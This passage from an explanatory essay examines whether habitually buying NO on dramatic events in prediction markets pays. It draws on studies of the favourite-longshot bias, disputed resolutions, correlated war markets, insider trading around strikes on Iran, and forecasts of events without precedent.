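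A NO buyer can also be right about the event and still lose because of how the market's rules define it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power. Its rules also counted him as losing power if he was "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Scott Alexander wondered whether half an hour stuck in a lift would qualify. With thousands of markets ending every month, he expected cases like this to decide some of them. For NO buyers, the riskiest rules are those that define the event more broadly than the question in the title.

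Sometimes the decision is wrong. In 2025 a Polymarket question about a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine resolved YES although there was no deal, as a commenter on Neyman's post complained. People who hold UMA's tokens vote on disputed outcomes, and the commenter argued that large holders can sway the result. Even a small risk of a wrong decision matters to a NO buyer who stands to gain 4 or 5 cents on the dollar.

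### When one crisis decides many markets

Staking 2% of the account on each market protects a bettor if the markets are mostly unrelated, but much less if they all depend on the same crisis. Someone who held NO on American strikes on Iran by the end of February, March and June 2026 would have lost all three bets on 28 February. NO shares on Khamenei's departure would have lost as well.

Suppose a bettor puts 2% of an account in each of ten such markets, with NO at 95 cents. If the crisis fizzles and they all resolve NO, the account grows by about 1%. If they all resolve YES, the account loses 20%, and the bettor needs 190 wins at the same price and stake to earn that back. The average return is the same as for ten unrelated markets with the same odds, but the bettor can go years without seeing the kind of loss that the 5-cent discount is meant to offset.

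Crispin's bot has no rule to prevent this. It excludes markets that Polymarket has grouped together, but two standalone markets can still depend on the same war. To avoid that, someone has to read the questions and limit the total stake on each crisis.

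## Whether buying NO makes money, and when it fails

Buying NO on dramatic events makes money only if other people pay too much for YES. The closest parallel in economics is the favourite-longshot bias, which researchers described in American horse racing in the 1940s. Longshots, which are bets whose low price implies they will probably lose, tend to return less per dollar than favourites, which have a high price.

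*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) tests for this bias in 588 million Polymarket trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. It counts shares bought below 10 cents as longshots and shares bought at 90 cents or more as favourites. If every buyer had held until resolution, longshots would have lost 19.35% of the money spent on them before fees, while favourites would have earned 0.83%.

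The figure for favourites is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60% to 1.07%. The interval for longshots is much wider, from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%, so the data don't rule out that longshots broke even.

The result also depends on how the returns are averaged. The 19.35% counts every dollar equally, so it mostly reflects the events that attracted the most money. When every market counts equally, longshots lost only 6.3%. When all the markets on one event count together, so that an election with twenty candidates counts once, longshots gained 4.1%. The losses were concentrated in events that Polymarket had split into many markets, and in events on which people spent the most. Favourites made a small profit under all three methods.

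| Category | Longshots, by dollar | Favourites, by dollar | Longshots, by market | Favourites, by market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −19.35% | +0.83% | −6.30% | +0.28% |
| Politics | −46.15% | +1.42% | −16.34% | +1.04% |
| Crypto | −12.63% | +0.54% | −14.84% | +0.64% |
| Sports | +18.11% | +0.14% | +2.43% | −0.23% |

The bias appears in politics and crypto under both of these methods, and in sports under neither. The 18% gain on sports longshots is very uncertain, with an interval from −75% to +111%. This result favors people who bet on the slogan, since its usual subject is closer to politics than to football.

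### Why a large loss on longshots leaves little for the other side

Betting against political longshots returns far less than the 46% their buyers lose, because a NO share costs far more than a YES share. If YES costs 5 cents and loses 19.35% on average, its buyer loses about 1 cent. The NO buyer gains that cent on a 95-cent share, a return of about 1%.

Most of the longshots in the study were much cheaper than that. They cost 1.17 cents on average and lost 0.23 cents, so a NO share bought at 98.83 cents would have returned about 0.23%.

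The 1.42% on political favourites is better, but the study doesn't adjust for how long buyers waited. Treasury bills at 4% a year earn as much in a little over four months, so a bettor who waited longer would have done better with the bills, even before fees.

Accounts that habitually bought favourites also earned less on them than other accounts did. Each month, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe picked out the tenth of accounts that had leaned most towards favourites over the previous six months, after allowing for differences such as how much they traded and in which categories. The next month, these accounts earned 0.25% on their favourites, compared with 0.88% for the rest. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe don't explain the difference. Perhaps habitual buyers are less choosy, or buy at 99 cents, when there is almost nothing left to win.

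The largest pricing errors were in the middle of the range. Shares bought at 60 to 65 cents paid out about 7 percentage points more often than their prices implied, a return of roughly 12%. Crispin's bot can buy in this range because its price cap is 65 cents. But it also buys below 50 cents, and shares at 35 to 40 cents paid out about 6 points less often than their prices implied. On these figures, a minimum price would help the bot more than its cap does. However, the figures combine YES and NO shares, so they don't show whether NO shares at 62 cents were underpriced or only YES shares were.

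### Do people overpay for YES?

Either YES or NO can be the longshot. When YES costs 92 cents, the longshot is NO at 8 cents. The favourite-longshot bias therefore supports buying NO at 95 cents and counts against buying it at 5 cents, as some copies of Crispin's bot do. Testing the slogan itself requires comparing YES with NO.

In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) studied trades on Kalshi, which publishes whether the person who accepted an existing offer was buying YES or NO. In markets about a particular person or company, these people bought YES in 60% of trades, although only 31% of the markets resolved YES. At every price level, YES cost more than it turned out to be worth. Bartlett and O'Hara credit Becker with finding a similar "Optimism Tax" on Kalshi earlier.

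One example is a market on whether the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend the Super Bowl in February 2026. YES opened at about 77 cents and stayed near that level until the day of the game, when he did not appear and the price collapsed. The traders who had posted offers, rather than accepting other traders' offers, made $1.18 million.

This is the best evidence that people overpay for bets that something will happen, but it doesn't mean that just anyone can profit by buying NO. The profits that Bartlett and O'Hara measured went to traders who posted offers and waited for someone to accept them. In markets about one person or company, such as those on Wahlberg's plans, these traders won on 63.4% of contracts. They gained 16.34 cents on each win and lost 23.13 cents on each loss, which left them 1.91 cents per contract before fees. A NO buyer who accepts an existing offer instead of waiting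 typically pays about 3 cents more than the midpoint between bid and offer. The main analysis also leaves out political markets, such as those on an invasion of Taiwan.

There is less evidence for Polymarket. Reichenbach and Walther studied more than 124 million trades there and found that people trade YES too much, according to the trade publication Investment Officer. They also found that prices were "accurate most of the time". Both can be true, because heavy buying doesn't make YES too expensive if enough other people are willing to sell.

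Qiu and Qiu did calculate returns on NO, in Polymarket's temperature markets. Their bets against unlikely temperatures lost slightly. They did better betting against likely ones, when YES was at 75 to 95 cents, in the last twelve hours before the day's peak. Only 20.7% of those NO shares won, but they were so cheap that the return was 50.7% after fees.

That result comes from 184 simulated trades in a single month, and the confidence interval runs from about 2% to 103%. The test also used average trade prices and ignored the gap between bids and offers, so a real bettor would have earned less. The result gives little support to the slogan, because the NO buyers in this test won when the expected temperature didn't occur, whereas people who say that nothing ever happens usually bet on the expected outcome.

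### Large bets on military action

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC) found that dramatic outcomes were underpriced in markets on military and defence matters, where 51.8% of longshot bets won, compared with 23.5% in election markets. The study defines a longshot bet as one account spending at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. It counted 66,425 such bets between January 2021 and mid-March 2026.

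If prices are accurate, bets at 35 cents or less should win at most 35% of the time. Traders on the other side of the military bets paid at least 65 cents a share and won 48.2% of the time. With each bet weighted equally, they lost an average of at least 16.8 cents a share.

This still doesn't measure what NO buyers earned, because ACDC counted any cheap share as a longshot, whether YES or NO, and left out smaller bets. NO buyers may have made enough from thousands of people betting $20 on a war to cover their losses to the big accounts. The bets also aren't independent, since one air strike can make a dozen of them win.

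The win rate also doesn't prove insider trading, as ACDC acknowledges. Longshots also do well when the public is wrong, as many did when Trump was elected in 2024. To look for insiders, ACDC checked whether a few accounts were winning unusually often. In markets that depend on a government, a military or another institution, 18% of accounts won at least nine in ten of their longshot bets, compared with 11% in markets that depend on the public, such as elections. But an account that made only one longshot bet and won it by luck also meets that threshold.

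Even a few insiders could ruin the strategy. Suppose a NO share in a market on an airstrike costs 95 cents and is worth 97 cents when the seller knows no more than the buyer. If the seller knows that the bombers have taken off, the share is worth nothing. If one seller in fifty knows this, the share is worth 0.98 × 97, or about 95 cents, on average, and the buyer roughly breaks even.

Insiders can buy NO too. Before the same Super Bowl, Jeff Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, according to press reports that Bartlett and O’Hara cite. Fraternity members bought NO on Bezos attending, and YES fell from about 70 cents to 30. But in a war market, a NO buyer is more likely than a YES buyer to be trading against an insider, because insiders are more likely to know that an attack is about to start than that none will come before the deadline.

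### Iran, Venezuela and Ukraine

The American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 is one example. Polymarket had markets on whether the United States would strike by particular days, and the strike came on the evening of Saturday 21 June. In the markets for Saturday, Sunday and Monday, ACDC found 19 longshot bets on a strike, worth $164,292 in total and mostly placed in the last few hours. The eight accounts behind the winning bets made $1.8 million.

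If all of that profit came from those bets, the accounts paid about 8 cents a share for YES, and NO cost about 92 cents. A strike was plausible because Israel had been bombing Iran for days, but buying NO was still reasonable because the United States used decoy bombers to hide the timing. Four of the eight accounts had bought almost only winning shares and sold few of them early, which ACDC treats as a possible sign of inside knowledge.

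The attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 surprised traders less. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) compares the prices of 25 markets that were open a week before the attack, each on whether America would strike by a different deadline. Three of them are shown below.

| Deadline | Price of YES | Cost of NO |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2026 | 20 cents | 80 cents |
| 31 March 2026 | 63 cents | 37 cents |
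| 31 December 2026 | 75 cents | 25 cents |

All three NO shares ended worthless. Of the 25 markets, only the seven with deadlines before the strike resolved NO. A bettor who refused to pay more than 65 cents would have stayed out of the 28 February market, but could still have bought NO in the other two.

Traders put the chance of a strike at 75% for 2026 as a whole but only 20% by 28 February, which means they thought a strike in 2026 had about a 27% chance of coming by then. Some people apparently had better information. Fan and colleagues cite reports that six new accounts earned about $1.2 million in the hours before the attack, mostly in the 28 February market.

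The same problem appears in a larger sample. Fan and colleagues collected 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen and checked Polymarket's prices a day before the first news report of each. The prices were on the right side of 50% for only 56% of these events, compared with all 51 of the central-bank decisions they also checked. They also estimate that only about an eighth of the information in prices on geopolitical events concerns when something will happen, while the rest concerns whether it will.

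This doesn't show that NO was a bad buy, because the sample includes only events that happened. Suppose traders correctly give each of a hundred possible coups a 20% chance, and twenty take place. The sample would include only those twenty and count them all as misses, even though every price was right.

Fan and colleagues also grouped markets on the same geopolitical question with different deadlines, and took a daily snapshot of each group's prices. The event happened within seven days of 494 of the 12,573 snapshots, or about 4%. Someone who bought NO on the coming week at random would have been right about 96% of the time, and would have needed to pay less than 96 cents a share to profit. Most traders already know that the slogan is right about most weeks.

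In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. ACDC cites press reports that traders placed longshot bets in the hours before the operation, and one trader made about $400,000. The market's deadline was not close, so a NO buyer who considered only the time remaining had no particular reason to worry that night.

The slogan clearly failed as a forecast when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States had warned of the invasion publicly for weeks, and many people dismissed the warnings. It is harder to say what the invasion would have cost a habitual NO buyer, because the trade records used by Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, and by Fan and colleagues, begin in November 2022.

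### Events without precedent

The pandemic, Zucker's main example of an event without precedent, is an even harder case. He points to Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who wrote in February 2020 that the coronavirus might kill tens of thousands of people. She had privately told her family to prepare for quarantine, but was more cautious in print to avoid sounding alarmist. Piper took the threat more seriously than most journalists, but the pandemic was still far worse than the bad scenario she described.

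Zucker thinks such caution is rational for the individual. Someone who warns of an unlikely disaster loses credibility if it doesn't come, while everyone shares the harm if nobody warns.

His other case is AI, which he compares to the Industrial Revolution. Income per person had barely grown for thousands of years before then, but that long record of nothing happening would not have helped a bettor in 1750 predict the change. Similarly, a high NO rate in past markets is little evidence about whether AI will transform the economy, since none of those markets was about anything similar.

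People who buy NO can reasonably reply that the price can already include this risk. They only have to believe that YES is overpriced, not that the event is impossible, and YES can be overpriced even if the event has no precedent.

The true chance of an event is hard to know. A NO share bought at 90 cents gains 4 cents on average if the chance of a new pandemic is 6%, but loses 4 cents if it is 14%. Zucker's evidence that markets are accurate doesn't settle what the true chance is, because it comes from questions that have already resolved. Neither the market nor the person betting against it has much of a record on events that are truly new.

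A trader can buy NO on an event and still expect it to happen after the deadline. According to Zucker, Metaculus forecasters put the median date for a general AI system at 2032. Someone who agreed with them could still buy NO, at the right price, on a general AI system by the end of 2028. If the system arrived in 2031, that NO share would already have paid out.

Prediction markets are least useful for forecasting human extinction. Zucker notes that such forecasts can go wrong because nobody would be left to reward. Traders therefore have no reason to hold YES shares until the end, even if they think the risk is high. A low YES price would then be weak evidence that extinction is unlikely, and an unbroken record of NO wins would be no evidence at all.
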